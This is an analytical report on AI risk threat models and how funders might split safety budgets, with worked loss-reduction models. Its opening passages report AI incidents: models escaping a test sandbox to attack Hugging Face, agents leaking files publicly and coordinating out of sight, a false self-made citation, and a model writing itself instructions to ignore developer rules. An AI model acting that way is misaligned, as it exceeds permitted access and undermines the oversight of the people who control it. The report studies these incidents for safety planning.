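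Both lists included the right category. The 2025 list also came close to describing the escape. Its cybersecurity entry warned that a highly autonomous model might get past OpenAI's sandboxing (isolation from other systems) or monitoring. The harm it described was to OpenAI's own ability to control other risks, but the models attacked another company.

The 2025 framework did require safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI used a dangerous model widely inside the company. AI Lab Watch considered this much better than the 2023 version, which had barely mentioned the subject. But testing a model is different from using it widely. Developers test models partly to find out which safeguards they need, so a new model may have fewer safeguards during its first tests than it will have later. The test that caused the harm in this case existed because cybersecurity was on the list.

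The lists don't cover groups of agents. This matters because a monitor that judges each agent separately may miss a plan they share. Each message could look harmless even if the messages together described an attack.

OpenAI's assessment of the models failed more clearly than either list. The company was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Pachocki's account in Constantin's article. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because this requirement is based on general capability, OpenAI does not have to judge correctly which models are dangerous at hacking.

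A defender of lists could object that any event looks new if it is described in enough detail. No list mentioned Hugging Face by name, for example, and nobody would call that a failure. A fairer test is whether the missing feature would have changed the safeguards. The victim's name would not have, but the other two features did. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also tests directly for secret cooperation between agents by having teams of its strongest models try to escape or to contact agents they should be isolated from.

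The episode therefore supports the critics' claim that threat models go out of date, but it also shows that a developer can update one within months. OpenAI had that chance because the break-in caused far less damage than the severe harm its framework is meant to prevent. The first example of another hazard may not be as mild.

### The misalignment cases of September 2026

On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing cases where its models behaved in unintended ways, along with six incidents it had not previously reported. The Indian Express describes several of the incidents.

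In October 2025 OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public data. When the model could not find the information it needed, it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite that file. In April 2026 a group of agents had to complete a workbook using only local files. They had trouble sharing the files, so one agent put them on the public internet and sent the others a link. In August an unreleased version of Astra wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers' rules. OpenAI said the version it later released had not done this.

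These cases depended on what a model was inclined to do, and uploading a file takes little skill, so a capability test could have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's three Tracked Categories concern what a model is able to do, but two of the 2025 Research Categories, sandbagging and Undermining Safeguards, also cover a model's "propensity".

Astra's instructions to itself fit Undermining Safeguards well. The false citation fits sandbagging only because the framework defines it broadly, as any behaviour that makes test results differ greatly from real performance. That includes cheating to get a better result, although OpenAI usually describes sandbagging as deliberate underperformance. The shared workbook case, in which agents leaked files while trying to finish an ordinary task, has no obvious place on the list and would not have come close to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

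Six cases that a company chose to disclose cannot show how common such behaviour is, but they are better evidence of how long disclosure can take. The public learned of the October 2025 case eleven months after it happened, and Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months late. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows about fivefold in eleven months. An outside body that relied on such reports would therefore update its list using evidence about much weaker systems than the current ones.

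### What experts would put on the list

If experts agreed on the most serious risks, a developer would have less room to add or remove named risks as its policy changed. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers in later rounds.

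The experts rated risks in their own areas on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), looking ahead to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. These five risks scored highest if companies and governments took no additional measures:

| Risk | Mean severity | Estimated chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
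|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The severity scores are almost equal, so a list of the top three would depend on differences of a few hundredths of a point. Developers could reasonably defend including weapons and cyberattacks, but competition between developers, centralisation of power and false information, three of the five risks, have no counterpart among OpenAI's Tracked Categories. Some of the labels also overlap. A model that helped someone make a bioweapon could fall under dangerous capabilities or weapons.

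The experts also each chose the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own areas. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8% of experts, followed by centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most popular choice got little more than twice that share. The five most popular risks received about 39% of all the choices, so most choices went to the other nineteen.

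A risk's rank also depended on how the researchers asked about it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own fields more alarming, or that the severity scale leaves out some of what worries them. They also included the welfare of AI systems as a risk, but the scale did not cover harm to AI systems, and the experts struggled to rate this risk.

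The study took place once, so it cannot show whether opinions are changing. Experts might give the same mix of answers every year. But because the answers vary so much, a developer who consulted a different group could get a different list even if no risk had changed. Saeri and colleagues also describe the percentages as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. Forecasting tournaments gave estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though they set a much higher bar for catastrophe. Repeating the study with the same experts would show how much their views change and how much the results depend on who takes part.

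### A catalogue that grows without many new categories

The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks described by other researchers and organisations. Peter Slattery and colleagues published the first version in August 2024, with 777 risks from 43 frameworks, sorted into 23 categories. By the time of the Delphi study, the repository had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, but the compilers had added only one category, for risks from interactions between AI systems, bringing the total to 24.

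This is some evidence that broad categories are stable, but it is weak because a compiler who already has 23 categories can usually fit a new entry into one of them. The growth in entries is equally weak evidence that risks are multiplying. Each new framework adds its own version of familiar risks such as bias or cyberattacks, so the number of entries rises whenever the compilers read more documents.

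However, researchers had named the one new category, risks from interacting AI systems, before OpenAI's agents set up their message board. OpenAI could have found it by comparing its list with a public catalogue, which is much easier than imagining a danger that nobody has described.

### Different catastrophes at different stages

Even a complete catalogue might give poor guidance if the most serious risks change as AI improves. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a different type of catastrophe dominates at each level of AI's abilities. They divide several dozen scenarios into three stages, according to whether the catastrophe happens before an AI system begins to improve itself, while it is rapidly improving and trying to escape confinement, or after it has taken over the world and begun pursuing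 its goals. A technical fault could also cause a system to break down at a late stage.

On this view, a list of hazards goes out of date when AI reaches a new level of ability, however long that takes. A developer that reviewed its list every January could be a whole stage behind after a year of fast progress. It would do better to tie each review to a rise in general capability, and an institute can schedule its repeat tests the same way.

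Turchin and Denkenberger's classification is based on scenarios, since nobody has observed an AI catastrophe at any of these stages. The events of 2026 also do not fit the stages exactly. The classification places escape from confinement in the period of rapid self-improvement, but the models that broke into Hugging Face left their test environment while trying to complete a task people had set. Dangers from different stages may arrive together. If they do, a developer should add new hazards to its list without assuming it can drop the old ones.

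### Estimating the chance of a new type of incident

A record of past incidents can give a rough idea of how often something new will happen. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on wartime work by Alan Turing. The *Good-Turing estimate* uses the number of types that have occurred exactly once:

Chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is *n*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of incidents so far and *n*₁ is the number of types seen only once. For example, using invented figures, if investigators have recorded 50 AI incidents and 6 types have occurred only once, the estimate is 6/50, or 12%.

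This works because an incident whose type occurs only once in the record would have looked new to someone who knew only about the other 49. This is true of 6 of the 50 incidents. If the next incident resembles a random draw from the same source, the chance that it will look new should also be about 6 in 50.

The estimate depends on how finely the investigators sort the incidents. Suppose ten of them count as "unauthorised access to a computer". The investigators might divide this type by whether a person ordered the attack, whether it happened during a test and whether several agents took part. If that creates three more types with one incident each, *n*₁ rises from 6 to 9 and the estimate to 18%. The estimate would be 100% if they treated every incident as its own type, and zero if they put everything under "AI incident".

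For this reason, investigators should calculate the estimate at more than one level of detail. With broad types, it estimates how likely the next incident is to need a new category, and with types based on who did what to whom, how likely it is to need a new threat model. The Hugging Face break-in would count as a familiar type in the first calculation and probably as a new one in the second. A low figure for categories and a high one for threat models would suggest keeping the specialist teams but revising their threat models often.

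Any such estimate is rough because the numbers are small. If, by chance, three types had been seen once instead of six, the estimate would have been 6%, and with nine it would have been 18%. The calculation also counts a leaked workbook and a deadly attack as one incident each, so it doesn't estimate the chance of a severe surprise.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes future incidents will come from the same mix of sources as past ones. Suppose that 40 of the 50 incidents involved chatbots and 10 involved autonomous agents, and that of the six types seen only once, one involved a chatbot and five involved agents. The estimated chance that the next incident is of a new type is then 1 / 40, or 2.5%, for chatbots and 5 / 10, or 50%, for agents. The overall figure of 12% is right only if four in five future incidents still involve chatbots. If four in five involve agents, the chance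 is about 40%.

When new kinds of AI system appear, the estimate will usually be too low, because most recorded incidents involve older kinds. Changes in reporting can also distort the estimate. A law that requires companies to report data leaks will add many incidents of a familiar type and lower the estimate, even if AI systems are behaving as unpredictably as before. An institute could reduce these errors by calculating a separate estimate for each kind of system and starting a new count when a new kind appears, although the first few counts would be too small for it to learn much from.

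## How a funder could divide a budget

A funder has to set next year's budget even if no one knows how often AI will cause a new kind of harm. Published accounts of AI safety spending give some idea of how funders have chosen so far, but they mostly use categories that don't separate work on named hazards from broader work.

### Where the money goes now

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025. Sorting those organisations by cause gives roughly this split:

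| Cause | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 29.4 | 86% |
| Biosecurity | 2.6 | 7% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 0.2 | Under 1% |
| Everything else | 2.1 | 6% |

The figures are midpoints, because some organisations work on more than one cause. The total for AI could be from $28.2 million to $30.6 million. In earlier years the fund seems to have given more to nuclear risk and to resilience against all hazards, but nobody has sorted the grants from those years as carefully.

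The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its public grants for AI safety totalled roughly $400 million in 2025 and may reach $1 billion in 2026. The best published breakdown, *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* (2024), counts $28 million of technical grants in 2024, when the programme was much smaller. Of that, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, mostly through one call for proposals. Funding for all other technical work fell 83%, from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The analysis sorted grants mostly by name, so it contains errors.

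Britain has the largest public programme for testing advanced models. In October 2025 its science ministry gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for that financial year and planned £60 million a year until 2030, enough to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). A year later the government added far more. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the main security items, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reports a unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents".

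| New British funding, autumn 2026 | £ million | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Biological |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Several, plus general research |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | 70 | Cyber |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Cyber |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Loss of control |

The trade body techUK puts the total for the first four items at £415 million in *Budget Bytes* (2026). Biology and cybersecurity receive £295 million of that, or 71%. The American agency that tests advanced models gets only $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

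The British institute also makes grants. Its largest programme, described in AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, awarded more than £27 million from several governments, companies and charities to over 60 projects on keeping AI systems under human control. A £5 million Challenge Fund pays for research on problems such as misuse and the protection of critical systems. The Systemic Safety Grants are the closest to general preparedness. The institute chose 20 projects for these grants to make society more resilient to AI-related risks, according to AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

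These totals don't show how much goes to named hazards and how much to broader work, so a funder would have to sort individual projects to find out. A dollar under "AI" could pay for a test of whether models help make a virus, an index of general capability or an emergency hotline. Money for "biosecurity" might pay for disease surveillance that would detect a natural outbreak as well as an attack. Even the 68% for evaluations covers a research method that can test for one hazard or for general ability.

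### Sorting one grant list

The AI Safety Fund, a joint fund set up by leading AI developers and philanthropists, is small enough to sort by hand. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million. Going by their titles and the organisations doing the work, they divide as follows:

| Type of work | Projects | Grantees |
|---|---|---|
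| Named hazard: biological | 3 | California Institute of Technology, Faculty AI, SecureBio |
| Named hazard: cyber | 3 | Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights, University of Illinois |
| Named hazard: loss of control | 1 | Apollo Research |
| Broad | 2 | Institute for Decentralized AI, University of Toronto |
| Doubtful | 2 | FAR.AI, FutureHouse |

That makes seven projects on named hazards, two broad ones and two that could be counted as either. FAR.AI is measuring the "safety-adversary gap" in language models. If this means how well safeguards withstand attackers, the results would be useful whatever the attacker wanted, but the threat model still includes an attacker. FutureHouse is building benchmarks for AI that designs experiments, which is a general scientific skill but matters to safety largely because of what it might do in biology.

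The classification of two of the seven is less certain. SecureBio's project title mentions only "large-scale harm", but the project counts as biological here because SecureBio specialises in biosecurity. Apollo Research is building monitors for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, and those monitors might also catch behaviour that nobody has listed. The two broad projects both study groups of interacting AI agents. Someone sorting more strictly could call that a named hazard too, since the MIT catalogue has a category for it.

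Depending on these choices, between five and eleven of the projects concern named hazards. No title mentions broad capability tracking, searching for unlisted risks or preparing to respond to an emergency. This is partly because two of the fund's four calls for proposals were for biosecurity and cybersecurity. The list does not give the amounts of individual grants, so the number of projects may be a poor guide to how the money was divided.

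A funder can also set out to look beyond the usual list and end up funding work on another named hazard. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) argues for testing "the right risks, not just the obvious ones". Of about $1.16 million in five grants, $700,000 went to tests of whether models manipulate people, which is already one of the four risks specified in the EU's Code. The other $465,000 or so paid for shared infrastructure: a common format for evaluation results, coordination among about 130 organisations, and polling and publicity to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. The grants were a reasonable way to fill a gap in testing, but none of them funded a search for unlisted risks.

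### The rule for the last pound

Suppose the last £100,000 that a funder gives to biology prevents twice as much harm as the last £100,000 it gives to emergency response. The funder should move money from emergency response to biology. As it does, the best biology projects run out and emergency response has to drop increasingly valuable work, so the gap narrows. The division is right when the last £100,000 prevents the same amount of harm in each area.

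The rule is about the value of the last unit of funding in each area, not the average. Biology could be the most valuable area of AI safety and still be a poor place for the next grant, if other funders have already paid for the best projects. An area with little funding may be a better choice, but low funding alone doesn't show that. In *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025), Open Philanthropy calls a near-total lack of funding a possible sign of both "great promise" and "great uncertainty".

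A funder may also run out of people before it runs out of money. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back, and that he and his colleagues found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. A funder in that position might do most good with its next pound by paying for another grantmaker or helping a researcher turn an idea into a proposal.

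### A worked example

A small model shows how the rule works. Suppose a funder has a budget of 100 and faces three named hazards, with expected losses of 40, 25 and 15 if nobody does anything about them. Unlisted risks add an expected loss of *U*. The funder spends *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ on the named hazards and *g* on general work, such as response teams and recovery plans. The loss that remains is:

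exp(−*g*/100) × [40 exp(−*x*₁/20) + 25 exp(−*x*₂/20) + 15 exp(−*x*₃/20) + *U*]

Here exp(*y*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *y*. Spending 14 on a named hazard halves the loss from that hazard, and another 14 halves what is left. General work reduces every loss, including *U*, but it takes 69 to halve them. These numbers are all invented to represent the belief that general work helps with everything but is less powerful than specialised work on a single hazard.

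Each extra unit spent on a named hazard removes about a twentieth of its remaining loss, so the last unit does equal good on each hazard when the remaining losses are equal. If the whole budget goes to named hazards, the best split is therefore 43 on the largest, 34 on the next and 23 on the smallest. This leaves a loss of about 4.66 from each, or 14.0 in total.

**Finding when general work becomes worthwhile.** At that point, another unit of work on a named hazard would prevent 4.66 / 20, or 0.233. A unit of general work would prevent a hundredth of everything that remains, (14.0 + *U*) / 100. The two are equal when *U* is about 9.3. With *U* = 5, general work would prevent less, so the best *g* is zero.

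Suppose *U* = 20, and let *r* be the loss that remains from each named hazard. The last unit spent on each hazard does as much good as the last unit spent on general work when *r* / 20 = (3*r* + 20) / 100. Multiplying both sides by 100 gives 5*r* = 3*r* + 20, so *r* = 10. Reducing the three hazards to 10 each takes 28, 18 and 8 units, which leaves about 46 for general work. The sum in the brackets is 10 + 10 + 10 + 20 = 50, and general work reduces it to 31.6.

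When *U* = 40, the same equation would give *r* = 20, but the smallest hazard starts at only 15, so the funder should spend nothing on it. For the other two hazards, 5*r* = 2*r* + 15 + 40, which gives *r* = 18.3. The funder spends 16 on the largest hazard, 6 on the next and about 78 on general work.

| Plan | General work | Loss if *U* = 5 | Loss if *U* = 20 | Loss if *U* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
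| All to named hazards | 0 | 19.0 | 34.0 | 54.0 |
| Best plan for *U* = 20 | 46 | 22.1 | 31.6 | 44.3 |
| Best plan for *U* = 40 | 78 | 25.9 | 32.8 | 41.9 |
| All to general work | 100 | 31.3 | 36.8 | 44.1 |

A funder that believes *U* is 5 will put everything into named hazards. If *U* is really 20, this mistake raises the loss by 2.4, from 31.6 to 34.0. If *U* is really 40, it raises the loss by 12.0. Planning for 40 when *U* is 5 raises the loss by 7.0. Moderate errors add little, because the loss changes slowly near the best plan.

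The answer depends just as much on how well general work performs. Suppose halving every loss takes 104 instead of 69. General work is then worth funding only once *U* reaches about 21, so a funder sure that *U* = 20 should spend nothing on it. Better drills and clearer standards for response teams could therefore change the best division as much as a better estimate of *U*.

The model also treats the budget as the only money in the field, which is roughly true for a large government programme but not for a small charity. Suppose other funders have already spent 100 on the named hazards, as in the first plan, and a charity has 10 to add. If *U* is 20, the charity's first unit prevents 0.34 if spent on general work and 0.23 if spent on a named hazard, so all 10 should go to general work. A small funder that copied the ideal division for the whole field would spend about half its money on named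 hazards, where it would prevent less.

### When work on one hazard helps with another

In the model, work on a named hazard reduces only the loss from that hazard. In practice it can also reduce the loss from others, as research on MERS vaccines did when COVID-19 appeared. If work on the named hazards also reduces *U*, each unit spent on them prevents more loss and leaves less for general work to prevent. General work is then worth funding only at a higher value of *U*.

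Britain's biosecurity money could also reduce unlisted risks within biology. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the new laboratory will first work on detecting biological threats early and on speeding up vaccines and treatments. Both would help in a natural epidemic or an attack that didn't involve AI. But they would do nothing about an AI agent that copies itself between computers, so a funder should estimate the spillover for each type of unlisted risk instead of adding the same bonus to all work on named hazards.

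A funder can also pay for spillover deliberately. Given two equally good proposals for biology tests, it could choose the one whose methods a cyber team could reuse, or add a small sum so that the biologists have time to write up their methods. Either option is likely to cost much less than a separate general programme.

### What monitoring is worth

Broad monitoring needs a separate calculation because it doesn't prevent harm directly. Its value comes from the chance that somebody names a new hazard early enough to act on it.

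Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new hazard will appear and cause a loss of 200. A timely response would halve the loss, saving 100. Without monitoring, the chance of a timely response is 20%, and with monitoring it is 50%, an increase of 30 percentage points. The expected benefit is:

0.10 × 0.30 × 100 = 3

Monitoring would therefore prevent 3 units of loss. Whether a funder should buy it depends on its price and on what else the money could do. In the plan for *U* = 20, general work has already reduced every loss by 37%, so the same monitoring would prevent about 1.9 units. The last unit of money in that plan prevents about 0.32 units of loss, so monitoring is a good purchase if it costs less than about 6 of the 100 units of money.

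The 30-point gain is in the chance of a timely response, which is harder to achieve than a timely warning. If monitoring raised the chance of a warning by 60 points but officials acted on only half of the warnings, the gain would be 30. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* raises a similar worry about the large share of grants for evaluations, which might reveal when dangerous systems emerge without stopping anyone from building them or prompting a response. A funder that pays for monitoring should find out who will receive the warnings and what they have the authority to do.

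False alarms reduce the value further. If the monitors are likely to raise one false alarm over the same period, and responding to it costs 1, the net benefit falls from 3 to 2. But the calculation leaves out how monitoring helps work on named hazards, for example by showing when to repeat a biology test.

### The objection that *U* cannot be known

The worked example assumes that the funder can estimate losses from unlisted risks. A critic could reasonably say that the calculation is worthless without that figure. Records of past incidents offer little help, because the Good-Turing estimate measures how often new types of incident occur, not how much harm they do.

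A funder that wants the lowest expected loss doesn't need to know *U* exactly. Because the remaining loss in the formula rises linearly with *U*, the funder needs only the average of the values it considers possible, weighted by probability. Suppose it gives *U* an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 40. The average is 12, which is above 9.3, so the best plan spends about 15 on general work. General work becomes worth funding once the chance of the higher value passes about one in eight. A funder that thinks unlisted risks are probably small can therefore still have a good reason to prepare for them.

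The critic can answer that these probabilities are guesses too, and probably low if the funder has just read a list of named hazards. But giving nothing to general work also relies on a guess that the average is below 9.3.

The philosopher Toby Ord published one such guess in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at about 1 in 30 over the next hundred years, defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gave the same estimate for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. Ord warned readers not to treat his estimates as precise or completely objective, and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

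A guess like Ord's can be turned into a budget. He puts unaligned AI and engineered pandemics together at 4 in 30 and unforeseen risks at 1 in 30, which is a quarter as much. The named hazards in the worked example add up to 80, so the same ratio gives *U* = 20, and the best plan would spend 46 on general work. If Ord's figure for unforeseen risks is three times too high, *U* is about 7 and general work should get nothing. If it is three times too low, *U* is 60 and general work should get about 91.

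Ord was not estimating *U* for an AI safety programme. His unforeseen risks include some that have nothing to do with AI, and it is unclear how many kinds of AI catastrophe he meant to include under unaligned AI. Still, uncertainty of a factor of three in either direction is modest for this subject, and it is enough to justify almost any division of the budget. The funder needs a way to decide that works even if nobody can narrow the range.

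### Reserves, robust plans and staged funding

A *fixed reserve* is the simplest response. The funder sets aside a share of its budget for general work and does not recalculate it every year. In the worked example, a reserve of 20 does fairly well unless *U* is large.

A *robust* plan avoids doing very badly at any of several values of *U*. To find one, the funder works out how far each plan would fall short, at each value, of the best plan for that value, then picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. For values of 5, 20 and 40, the funder would spend about 42 on general work.

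| Plan | General work | Shortfall if *U* = 5 | Shortfall if *U* = 20 | Shortfall if *U* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to named hazards | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 12.0 |
| Fixed reserve | 20 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Robust plan | 42 | 2.8 | Under 0.1 | 2.8 |

With the robust plan, a funder doesn't have to say which value of *U* is most likely, but it still has to choose the range of values. An official who wanted more money for general work could get it by adding *U* = 100 to the list. The funder should therefore choose the range before seeing how each option would divide the budget.

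*Staged funding* postpones part of the decision. The best plans for 5, 20 and 40 all spend at least 16 units on the largest named hazard and 6 on the next, so a funder could commit those 22 units immediately and decide on the rest as it learns more. When monitoring or an incident reveals a new hazard, the funder can move money to it.

Moving money to a newly identified hazard can reduce losses substantially. Suppose the unlisted loss of *U* = 20 that the funder planned for was really a 10% chance of a single hazard with a loss of 200. If the hazard turns out to be real and the funder changes nothing, the remaining loss is about 145. If the funder moves 14 units from general work to the new hazard in time, the remaining loss is about 94. This assumes that specialists are available and that new work is as effective as established work, which may be optimistic in the first year. The example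 also ignores the damage that known hazards can do while the funder keeps money back.

**A company** would probably do best with a fixed reserve. Its safety staff work towards release dates, so they can easily postpone a search for unlisted risks that no release depends on. The company could, for instance, promise 10% of its safety staff's time and computing power to open-ended risk identification and incident response. Outsiders could check this more easily than a calculation based on *U*. The company would need to define what counts towards the 10%, or managers might meet the target by relabelling ordinary tests. Most of its money should still go to the hazards its own models create, since nobody else can build safeguards into those models.

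A robust plan suits **a government institute** better. The institute has to keep the support of ministers and experts who disagree about *U*, and it hires permanent staff whom it cannot easily replace if its first guess was wrong. The public also bears the loss if a serious risk is on nobody's list. The institute could agree with its critics on a range of values for *U*, publish it, and keep a permanent general team of the size the range implies.

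It could also commit some of the money in stages. DSIT has allowed itself to move some research money between years, reassign money that a programme doesn't spend, and cut work that isn't producing results. A permanent response team would still need protection from these rules after a quiet year.

**Philanthropists** have the most to gain from staged funding, because they can usually act without a new law or a government spending review. Founders Pledge paid for a six-month task force on manipulation to produce results before the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Short grants suit this kind of work but make it hard to keep a response team together, since good staff may leave if they don't know whether their jobs will continue. A funder could give the team several years of basic support and stage only the money for particular projects.

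Staged funding also requires the funder to be strict about which new information justifies changing the budget. American biodefence spending rose enormously after the anthrax letters, and a philanthropist who follows headlines could react the same way on a smaller scale. It would help to write down beforehand which findings would change the budget and by how much. One such finding might be two independent teams reproducing a dangerous ability.
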